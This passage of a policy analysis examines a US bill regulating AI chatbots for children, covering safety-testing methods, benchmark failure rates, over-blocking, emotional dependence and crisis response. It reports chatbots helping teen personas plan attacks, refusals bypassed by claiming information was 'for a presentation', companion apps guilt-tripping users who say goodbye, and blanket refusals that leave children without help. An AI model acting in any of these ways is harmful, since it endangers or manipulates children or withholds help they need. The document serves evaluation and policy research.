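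- includes graphic violence or sexually explicit conduct;
- depicts a child or anyone else "engaging in obscene matter" or child sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes;
- encourages physical or severe emotional harm to others; or
- encourages or promotes suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm.

Section 4(a)(6) adds rules against sexual exploitation. A chatbot may not engage in sexually explicit conduct or instruct a child to do so. It may not solicit, help or encourage any user to create sexualized depictions of a child, including manipulated images. It also may not involve a child user in obscene matter or child sexual abuse material, or depict anyone engaging in either.

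The first of these rules lacks the words "to a child user", which limit the content bans. Read literally, it would stop a company from offering an erotic chatbot to verified adults. A court might well reject that reading, because the paragraph's heading refers to the exploitation of a child. But willful violations of this paragraph carry the bill's $10,000 penalty, so a company would want to be sure that the rule doesn't cover adults. Congress could add the missing words to that rule alone and leave the ban on sexualized depictions of children in force for every user.

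The bill also leaves unclear how far its sexual rules cover text. It borrows its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from a federal criminal law that is aimed at pictures and video and lists "actual or simulated" sexual acts. A written role-play might count as simulated, but Congress should settle that in the bill, because the programs it covers mostly produce text.

### Why "knowingly or recklessly" is hard to apply

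A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely nineteen times and dangerously the twentieth. If the chance of a harmful reply is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to a prompt, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly miss it. Twenty runs would reveal it only 18% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300 runs. If 20 runs produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

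Read literally, the bill would prevent almost any company that tested thoroughly from offering a chatbot to children. If a company runs 300 tests and finds three replies that encourage fasting, it knows that its chatbot generates banned content, and the bill sets no rate below which it may still release the product.

A company that avoided testing would also risk liability, because it would have violated the duty to assess risks, and courts often treat disregarding an obvious danger as reckless. The FTC would probably read the ban together with the duty to "reasonably mitigate" risks, and pursue companies that ignored bad results rather than those with a low, documented failure rate. It would have a much easier case against a company that ignored repeated complaints about its chatbot praising starvation diets.

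Congress could make this reading explicit by protecting providers that test properly, fix the problems they find and keep monitoring the product after release. Companies might then do only the minimum needed for protection. Still, this protection seems better than a rule that makes a company's own testing the best evidence against it.

### How a provider would test

A tester usually starts with a persona, an invented child with an age, a situation and something to ask. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, specifying each teenager's opening message, what the teenager might reveal later and what a safe reply should include. A language model then played the teenager and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. In *Beyond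 "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a member of the research team typed the child's part instead, which is simpler but harder to repeat thousands of times.

Testing a chatbot with single questions is easy but misses many of its failures. Mock and colleagues ran conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot refused a request, they copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, with the teenager accepting the refusal in one version and pushing back in another. Pushing back raised the failure rate on substance misuse by 11.9 percentage points. Because the conversations were identical up to the refusal, the increase probably comes from the teenager's persistence rather than from a harder topic.

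Chatbots need separate tests for younger children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and gave them to 13 models. They scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as content safety, emotional support and whether a child could understand them. Telling a model that it was answering a child of that age raised scores by an average of 1.67 points. A provider that knows only that a user is under 18 could not safely give the same instruction. In longer simulated conversations, quality fell by as much as 0.96 points.

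People are the best judges of a chatbot's replies, but they are slow and they disagree. Most researchers therefore have a second language model score most of the replies and check a sample of its scores against human ratings. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), two parents who rated the same replies agreed 78% of the time, and the automated scores matched parents' ratings about as closely as parents matched each other. Mock and colleagues report that their automated judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings concerned whether a safety criterion applied. Agreement on how well the chatbot had done was only moderate.

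The judge should also be independent of the product. apgard, which runs a benchmark on young people's mental wellbeing, never uses the model it is testing as the judge. In CAREBench, Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 70% of the weight in each score and was also one of the models tested. Human ratings provide a check on any favoritism, but a company still shouldn't use its own model to grade the safety of its product.

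### An example: eating disorders

A provider might identify the risk that its chatbot will help a child with an eating disorder lose weight, but many such children won't mention a disorder. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum, whose users were not necessarily minors. A typical question might mention a "UGW", or ultimate goal weight, and ask how to lose 20 pounds in a month. The models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when the question came alone as when it came with a short user biography. Explicit signs of an eating disorder improved safety scores by 10 to 14 points.

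The provider therefore needs some personas who drop hints and others who state a diagnosis. The personas should also differ in race, gender and body size, because Wang and colleagues found that safety also varied with all three, and most with body size. The provider might write four personas, including a heavier boy and a wrestler trying to make a weight class. It could ask 50 questions as each persona and repeat every question 20 times, for 4,000 replies. It could then add 800 long conversations in which the child rejects the first safe answer, and 1,000 replies to ordinary questions, such as what to eat before a race or how to write a school report on anorexia.

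Clinicians would help write the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues graded replies as high, medium or low risk, recorded flat refusals separately, and gave no credit for a disclaimer attached to harmful advice. They also looked for less obvious failures, such as helping a user hide symptoms.

After the first round, the provider could instruct the model not to give children calorie targets or weight-loss schedules, and to suggest regular meals and a conversation with a doctor or trusted adult. It could add a filter that blocks replies containing such targets. It should also call any helpline the chatbot recommends to check that it works. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that when testers posed as a teenager with anorexia, Meta AI offered a hotline that had been disconnected since 2023.

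The provider would then run the whole test again, with some new questions in case it had merely fixed the old ones. These invented results show why one retest might not be enough:

| Round | Harmful single replies (of 4,000) | Harmful long conversations (of 800) | Ordinary questions refused (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | 120 (3%) | 96 (12%) | 20 (2%) |
| New instructions and filter | 12 (0.3%) | 16 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
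| Narrower filter | 14 (0.35%) | 18 (2.25%) | 30 (3%) |

The first filter made the chatbot safer but also blocked the school report. The narrower filter is slightly less safe but makes the product much more useful, and the provider would have to document why it considered that tradeoff reasonable. The provider would also know that about one in 44 long conversations still went wrong. Under the annual audit, an outside examiner would later run similar tests.

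Large AI companies already have staff who do this work, but most small developers don't. Those developers can run open-source tests such as KORA on their own products, although a general benchmark would not replace tests designed for a particular app.

### How current chatbots perform

The most detailed recent results come from Mock and colleagues, who ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot configurations in November 2026, through the companies' developer interfaces. They scored the chatbots on 22 criteria. They ran each scenario both without an added instruction and with one that said the user was 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. The table totals their counts for some of the best-known models.

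| Model | Reasoning setting | Failures, no instruction | Failures, teen instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Extra high | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 31.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Maximum | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Minimal | 40.1% | 14.5% |
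| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 43.4% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 52.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium | 61.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 61.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 62.4% | 35.5% |

A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these percentages do not mean that Gemini gives dangerous advice in most conversations. Many of the criteria also concern missed chances to help rather than content that the bill bans. But the models differ widely, and a simple instruction has a large effect. Since the bill requires providers to sort children from adults anyway, telling the model that its user is a minor would take them little extra work.

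A provider should test the version that children use. With the teen instruction, Muse Spark failed about twice as often on its minimal reasoning setting as on its highest one. A company that assessed only its best paid version could therefore badly underestimate the risk to children using a cheaper one.

Newer models are not reliably safer. The three Gemini models performed almost identically without the instruction, although the newer ones did better with it. Herlin found that scores fell by about 11 points across three consecutive Grok releases, while Anthropic's models improved steadily. In Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' June 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. That benchmark tested seven models on 500 single prompts, three times each, and failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. However, eight of its twelve risk categories involve people trying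 to exploit children, so its overall rates are a weaker guide to what a child would encounter. Fable 5 failed 26% of the prompts in which a young user treated it as a therapist.

KORA also tested finished apps, which include filters and account settings that tests of bare models miss. Its testers had an AI play children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17 on 11 apps, and KORA graded 47% of the 1,144 conversations as failing. Ten of the apps let a child share her full name, where she lived and her school schedule without warning her against it. Apps made for education did better than general assistants and companions. But KORA ran only four conversations per risk on each app, too few to compare two apps on a single risk such as eating disorders.

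An older study, from August 2025, is a useful model for repeated testing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created personas for three 13-year-olds, with interests in self-harm, weight loss, and alcohol and drugs. It wrote 60 prompts and sent each to ChatGPT 20 times. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) rated 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful and said testers could easily get around refusals by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation. The weight-loss persona received the highest share of harmful replies, 66%, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, so these are not current failure rates.

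In a later study with CNN, CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the attacker. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The bill's wording raises harder questions about requests that most parents would want a chatbot to answer.

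### A massacre, a condom and a wrestling match

A 15-year-old studying the Vietnam War might ask a chatbot what happened at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in 1968. A short summary would be safe, but survivors' testimony might count as "graphic violence", which the bill does not define. The ban applies to any content that "includes" such violence, even content that condemns it, and has no exception for education. A cautious provider might leave out the testimony and give the student a vaguer account than her textbook does.

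A 16-year-old who asks how to use a condom is better protected, because the bill's definition of "sexually explicit conduct" excludes "educational or healthcare-related content". An ordinary explanation would therefore not violate the sexual content rules. But the exclusion does not cover the separate ban on instructions for unlawful activities. In California, where the age of consent is 18, a cautious lawyer might worry that the chatbot was instructing a minor in something unlawful. The FTC would be unlikely to bring such a case, but a company might block the answer anyway.

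The word "unlawful" covers much more than crime. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis, describes the ban as covering "criminal activity", but the bill's wording could include a school walkout that breaks attendance rules. If the sponsors meant only crime, they should write that into the bill.

The wording of the ban on activities that may be lawful for adults but are risky for children fits wrestling, a sport in which teenagers get hurt, though Congress presumably had things like drinking and gambling in mind. The definition of covered harm narrows the ban by requiring that use of the chatbot proximately cause the harm. A chatbot's explanation of a takedown has little to do with a knee injury in a supervised practice. But if a teenage wrestler asks how to lose eight pounds before tomorrow's weigh-in, instructions for dehydrating herself could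 cause harm directly and might also promote "extreme weight-loss practices".

### The danger of blocking too much

Critics can fairly object that the bill gives companies strong reasons to block harmful answers but almost none to provide useful ones. The easiest way to pass a safety test is to refuse everything. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a program that answered every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, and their automated judges rated it acceptable 99.9% of the time. The researchers designed their benchmark to measure only harmful compliance, so a provider that used it alone could not tell whether a chatbot that scored well was also useful.

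Refusing to answer can harm a child. Arif and colleagues found that when nothing showed that the user was a child, 83.8% of replies to self-harm questions were refusals without adequate guidance. Wang and colleagues argue that blanket refusals work poorly for eating disorders because they treat ordinary questions about food as signs of illness and withhold useful advice. A product can also block too much and too little at the same time. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI took part in planning dangerous activities with teenagers while dismissing their legitimate requests for support.

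The bill's exemption for educational and health content covers only sexually explicit conduct, so it would not apply to the student's question about My Lai. The sponsors have a stronger defense in the wording of the bans, most of which apply only to content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for something harmful. A chatbot could explain why people develop anorexia, or discuss a novel in which a character dies by suicide, without violating them. The worst over-blocking would therefore come from companies reading the bill too cautiously, although its undefined terms give them reason to.

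The risk assessment could counter this caution, but it does not clearly require providers to consider the information that children lose because of the safeguards, as it does the effects on "access to information" that result from child safety risks. Congress could require providers to measure both, as in the eating disorder example, and extend the exemption for educational and health content to graphic violence. Both changes would make it easier for a company to defend a good answer to a difficult question without weakening the bans on encouraging self-harm or eating disorders.

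## Preventing emotional dependence and confusion with a person

A chatbot could avoid all the content the bill bans and still persuade a lonely 13-year-old that it loves her and suffers when she logs off. To address this, Section 4(a)(5) of the U.S. Senate text requires a recurring notice that the child is talking to an AI and bans output that could make the chatbot seem human. Most of the nine kinds of output the ban lists concern manipulation rather than mistaking the chatbot for a person, so it is hard to tell what the rule forbids.

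### The notice every 30 minutes

A provider would have to give each child "a clear notice" that she is interacting with an AI system or receiving content from one, and repeat it at least every 30 minutes of interaction. The notice's language and format would have to be obvious and appropriate to children. Adults whose age has not been verified would also see it.

State laws require fewer reminders. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. The House-passed version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) set the interval for minors at one hour. A child who chatted for 100 minutes would see three reminders under the SAFE KIDS Act, one under the Washington bill and none under California's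 law.

The SAFE KIDS Act doesn't require a notice at the beginning of each interaction, as the Washington text did. If the 30-minute count restarts with every conversation, a child who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every day after school might see the notice only once. A permanent label on the screen may not be enough either, since the bill requires the provider to "reinforce" the notice. A talking toy would presumably have to say the notice aloud.

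### The nine kinds of barred output

The bill forbids a provider to "knowingly or recklessly" make available to a child a chatbot whose output would reasonably lead a child of the same age to believe that she is interacting with a human, "including":

- explicit claims to be sentient, conscious or human;
- output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, primary reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, or similar dependence or confusion;
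- role-play or a simulated relationship that "materially interferes with real-world relationships";
- encouragement to withhold information from a parent or other trusted adult;
- output designed to discourage breaks or to suggest that the child needs to return frequently;
- requests for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending, framed as necessary to maintain the relationship;
- facilitation of product advertising during the interaction;
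- attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose; and
- discouragement from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional, parent or other trusted adult.

Some violations would be obvious, such as a character that threatens to leave a 12-year-old unless she buys it a virtual ring. Others depend on context. Suppose a boy describes his parents' fights and the chatbot replies, "You can talk to me whenever it gets bad at home." That is a kind offer to a frightened child at midnight. But if the chatbot repeats it every night and never mentions an aunt or a school counselor, it may be promoting primary reliance on itself.

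The rule on dependence covers only output "designed" to cause it, and nobody at the company designed that sentence. A court might require proof of what the company intended, or it might decide that a product tuned to keep users talking was designed to cause dependence. The rule on breaks has the same problem. "Good luck on your math test! Come back and tell me how it went" could be ordinary friendliness or a way to get the child to return tomorrow.

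Whether role-play is lawful depends on the child's life outside the conversation. "I saved you a seat at the dance, and I only want to dance with you" is harmless to a girl writing a romance with her friends, but may harm one who skips the real dance to continue the story. The provider sees only the conversation, so it might not learn that the role-play has interfered with her life until she mentions it.

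Health advice raises a similar difficulty. A chatbot that says "That sounds like a panic attack. Try breathing out slowly" is naming a condition and suggesting a remedy, so a cautious company might have its chatbot only recommend a doctor. The exemption for medical devices would help few products. As drafted, it covers only chatbots that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates under both medical device law and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. But the FDA does not enforce HIPAA, which mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. An FDA-cleared therapy app sold directly to families might therefore still not qualify.

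The rule on withholding information is also too broad. It has no exception for harmless secrets, so it could stop a chatbot from helping a child plan a surprise party for her mother.

### A narrow and a broad reading

"Including" normally introduces examples of the category before it, which here is output that would make a child think she was talking to a human. Of the examples listed, only a claim to be human plainly belongs in that category. A chatbot can discourage a child from taking a break, or even claim to be conscious, without hiding that it is an AI.

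Under a narrow reading, output on the list violates the rule only if it would also lead the child to believe that the chatbot was human. A companion app could then let its character say, "I'm only an AI, but I get so lonely when you leave. Please stay." The notice that section 4(a)(5) also requires would widen this loophole, because a provider that had reminded the child every half hour could argue that no reasonable child would still be confused.

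Other parts of the bill would close some of this gap. Section 5(a) bans advertising to children. Section 5(e) bans any "user interface design, feature, or technique" that interferes with a reasonable child's autonomy or choices, and a provider could violate it through negligence alone. This second ban might cover the lonely character's plea, though a company could reply that a sentence in a conversation is not part of the interface. But the duty to mitigate risks applies only to risks of a covered harm. A chatbot that encouraged a child to keep an ordinary secret from her parents might not violate any part of the bill.

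Under a broad reading, each of the nine kinds of output is unlawful whether or not the child knows that she is talking to a chatbot. A chatbot could still remember the name of a child's dog, play a wizard or comfort her after a breakup. It could even play her boyfriend, as long as the role-play did not materially interfere with her relationships and stayed within the rules on sexual content.

The sponsors probably intended the broad reading. The rule's heading mentions "inappropriate dependence" as well as misleading impressions that a chatbot is human, and the narrow reading would leave most of the list with almost no effect. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) also said the bill's safeguards would "prohibit emotional manipulation or dependence". But the sentence that creates the duty favors the narrow reading, and a company facing penalties would have good reason to argue for it.

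Washington's legislators avoided this problem. Their bill prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and lists examples. The House version's examples about isolation, secrets, breaks and gifts are almost identical to those in the SAFE KIDS Act, but in Washington's bill they fit the category. The final bill has the same opening (Mayer Brown, 2026). The governor signed it on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress could copy Washington's opening or split the federal rule into a ban on passing as human and a separate ban on the listed outputs.

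### Imitating emotion would still be legal

The bill doesn't mention mimicking emotions and would not ban chatbots from doing it. Deseret News reported that the bill would ban them from "mimicking human emotions". Senator John Curtis's office had used that phrase in a press release, but only to describe a ban on mimicking emotions "to isolate children or foster unhealthy emotional dependence".

A chatbot could therefore tell a child, "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful." Saying "I missed you today" would be closer to a violation. It implies a feeling but does not explicitly claim consciousness, so it would probably be lawful to say to a teenager who knows what a chatbot is. It might still violate the rule if a typical six-year-old would take it as a sign that they were talking to a person.

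### What causes dependence

The surveys that link AI companions to loneliness cannot show which causes the other. Randomized trials can, because chance decides who uses which chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. The researchers made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to bond. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and talked about experiences they had never had. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

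On scales of 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship than people with the colder ones. Their reliance on the chatbot was about 3 points higher. The differences were modest, but the warm manner caused them. In a separate trial, 1,506 adults had only one conversation each, and the warmer versions had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later, which suggests that the attachment builds with repetition.

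Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics with the warmer version, the figure was one in 11. This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

The trial did not find the benefits that companion apps promise or the loneliness that critics fear. After four weeks, the estimated effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average.) The chatbot's effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, was too small to detect. People who discussed emotional topics ended with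 slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a real companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

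*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. More daily time with the chatbot was correlated with greater loneliness, more dependence on it and less socializing with other people at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for participants' starting scores. The association was stronger for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, than for loneliness, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a four-point scale.

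The researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted. Someone having a bad month might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than using none. Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, far less than the months of intense conversation in the Setzer and Raine cases.

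### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots designed for emotional support can help some people. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 university students aged 18 to 32 to an AI program, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen more and well-being had risen more in the AI group than in either of the others, and these advantages remained three months later. The bill's ban on attempting to treat mental health problems would probably apply to such a program if a company offered it to 17-year-olds, unless it met the medical device exemption.

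Support from a chatbot may also help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely later, but they also tended to become more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from people in their lives saw more of the benefit and less of the risk. These survey results do not establish cause, but they suggest that the bill is right to be more concerned with isolation than with emotional support itself.

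### What is known about children

None of these trials included anyone under 18. *What Parents Can See* (2026) notes that researchers have not studied the benefits of AI companions for adolescents specifically. The main experiment with children tested how they reacted to a chatbot's style, not how using a chatbot affected them.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was affectionate and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and said that AI doesn't have feelings. Among children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot and 14% the neutral one. Parents also preferred the affectionate chatbot, but by a smaller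 margin, 53% to 29%.

The children rated the affectionate chatbot 3.6 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.8 for the neutral one, but did not find the affectionate one significantly more helpful. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral style, by about half a standard deviation or slightly more. Children with the fewest people to turn to may therefore be the most drawn to an affectionate chatbot. But the children in the experiment only read conversations for a few minutes, so it can't show whether they would have become dependent.

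Online posts illustrate what dependence can look like. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found accounts of attachment that disrupted their social lives and schoolwork. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), about 20% of posts by Character.AI users described emotional attachment. People with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to post about it, so neither analysis can estimate how common dependence is among teenagers.

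### Manipulative farewells

Many people say goodbye to a companion chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a chance to manipulate them before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

They then tested six companion apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used guilt, pressure, a tempting hint or some other tactic to keep the user there.

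| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay, although even with no such pressure in 200 replies, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The tests are from 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

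De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed an average of 16 more seconds. Those who received the reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. A character that grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go kept people for 63 seconds.

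The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the more aggressive messages made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Many continued out of politeness, including some who reassured the chatbot while trying to leave. A child who has learned not to walk away from someone who is upset might find it harder to leave than an adult would, but the experiment did not test children. It also measured only a single conversation, so it does not show that these messages cause lasting dependence.

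Under the broad reading, the rule against discouraging breaks would cover most of these tactics. Washington's House version was more precise, naming simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user tries to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Adding that example to the SAFE KIDS Act would spare the FTC from having to prove that a company designed such responses to discourage breaks.

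### Whether reminders help

The bill's notice rests on the assumption that a child who remembers she is talking to software is less likely to depend on it. The evidence for this is weak. In an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains, the researchers reason that some people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or spread gossip at school, and that confiding makes them feel closer to it.

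Similarly, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues generally saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, yet 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could do harm. A lonely person may feel lonelier when told that the only one listening isn't human. In the worst case, they suggest, a reminder could encourage someone to think of death as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether a reminder would have contributed, and both call for more research.

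The study by Kim and colleagues gives more support for disclosure, since children felt less close to the chatbot that said AI has no feelings. But that chatbot also spoke more coldly throughout, so the disclosure may not have caused the difference. A brief notice every 30 minutes from an otherwise affectionate character might have much less effect.

A reminder still seems worthwhile for a young child who mistakes the chatbot for a person, but it is a poor remedy for a 15-year-old who knows she is talking to an AI and loves it anyway. The bill doesn't let providers delay the reminder, so it could appear just as a child is describing thoughts of suicide. Congress could let providers postpone it briefly during a crisis, and let the FTC adjust the wording and timing as evidence improves. In the meantime, providers could pair the reminder with a suggestion to talk to someone the child trusts.

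### Where the behavior comes from and what a provider can change

Language models learn from text that includes love letters and scenes in which someone begs a partner to stay, so they can reply manipulatively when a user says goodbye, even without being instructed to. How often they do this depends on later training and on the product built around the model.

In that later training, companies typically reward the model for replies that people prefer, often judged from a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warmer versions of the model 11 points more engaging than colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while attachment had grown. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much its users would like a warm chatbot a month later, and might not notice that some were becoming dependent.

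Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version and fell with the warmest, which seems to have put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer, with the typical 2025 model approaching the level that produced the most attachment. This supports covering general assistants as well as companion apps, as the bill does.

Business incentives can push in the same direction. Companion apps earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements when people stay longer. If a company tests two versions of a character and keeps the one with longer sessions, it may end up with a character that makes users feel guilty for leaving, even if nobody designed it to. De Freitas and colleagues observed the apps from outside, so they could not tell which companies had written such tactics and which had let them develop.

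A chatbot's character is easier to change than the model behind it, because companies and users create characters by writing instructions. A character described as a jealous boyfriend who hates being alone will probably plead with a child to stay. For children's accounts, a provider could remove such instructions and add a rule that every character must accept a goodbye the first time. A platform with millions of user-made characters would need to apply that rule automatically, because it could not review each one by hand.

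A chatbot's memory may contribute less to emotional dependence than it appears to. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, which had little effect on people's attachment. People did rate these chatbots as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, and as more conscious, by 4.5 points. The bill would let parents limit memory, but changing how the chatbot talks would probably do more to prevent dependence.

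A provider could test its changes by repeating the farewell experiment with child personas, saying goodbye a few hundred times to each popular character. It should also follow real users for weeks and measure whether they sleep, see friends and feel able to stop, rather than how long they use the app. The changes might hurt its business less than it expects. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app. In Kirk's trial, the colder chatbots became more engaging over the month.

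## Responding to a child in crisis

Some children will tell a chatbot that they want to die, even if its provider follows the rules on content and dependence. Section 4(a)(4) of the U.S. Senate text would require every provider to write a crisis-response protocol before release, maintain it and follow it. The protocol would have to cover any conversation that indicates a user is at risk of a covered harm, "including suicidal ideation, self-harm, or harm to others". The Commerce Committee later put a weaker version of this requirement into the CHATBOT Act.

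Because a harm is covered only if the chatbot proximately caused it, a company could argue that the protocol doesn't apply to a girl who wants to die because of bullying at school. The sponsors can't have intended that, judging by their own examples. Congress could fix this by requiring a protocol for any risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, whatever its cause.

### Detecting a child at risk

Support, referral and notice to a parent all begin when the provider or the chatbot "determines" that a child is in danger. The bill doesn't set an accuracy standard for that determination, so a company whose detector misses more children would have to act less often. The FTC could respond that the protocol has to cover "any conversation" that indicates risk, and the annual auditors would check it, but the bill doesn't set a limit on how many children a detector can miss.

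The model may recognize danger itself, or the company may run a separate program that scores conversations for warning signs. Either method usually works when a child is explicit. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that chatbots struggle when the risk is indirect, ambiguous or spread over many messages, which is how teenagers often talk about suicide. In one study it describes, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when users mentioned a painful event, such as losing a job, and then asked about something like the height of local bridges.

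Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, found the same weakness in a pilot study of ten therapy and companion bots. All ten reacted immediately to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three supported a fictional depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The bots endorsed nearly a third of the harmful proposals that the simulated teenagers made. The two companion bots endorsed 58%, and the eight therapy bots endorsed 25%.

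Newer models still have this problem. In the November 2026 tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 52% of the cases where it came up. Telling the chatbot the user was a teenager didn't lower this rate. The researchers also compared the reasoning that some models write before they reply with the warning signs in the conversation. In 30% of opening turns, the reasoning mentioned the warning sign without treating it as a risk. A better detector would therefore have to interpret what a child has already said, as well as collect more of it.

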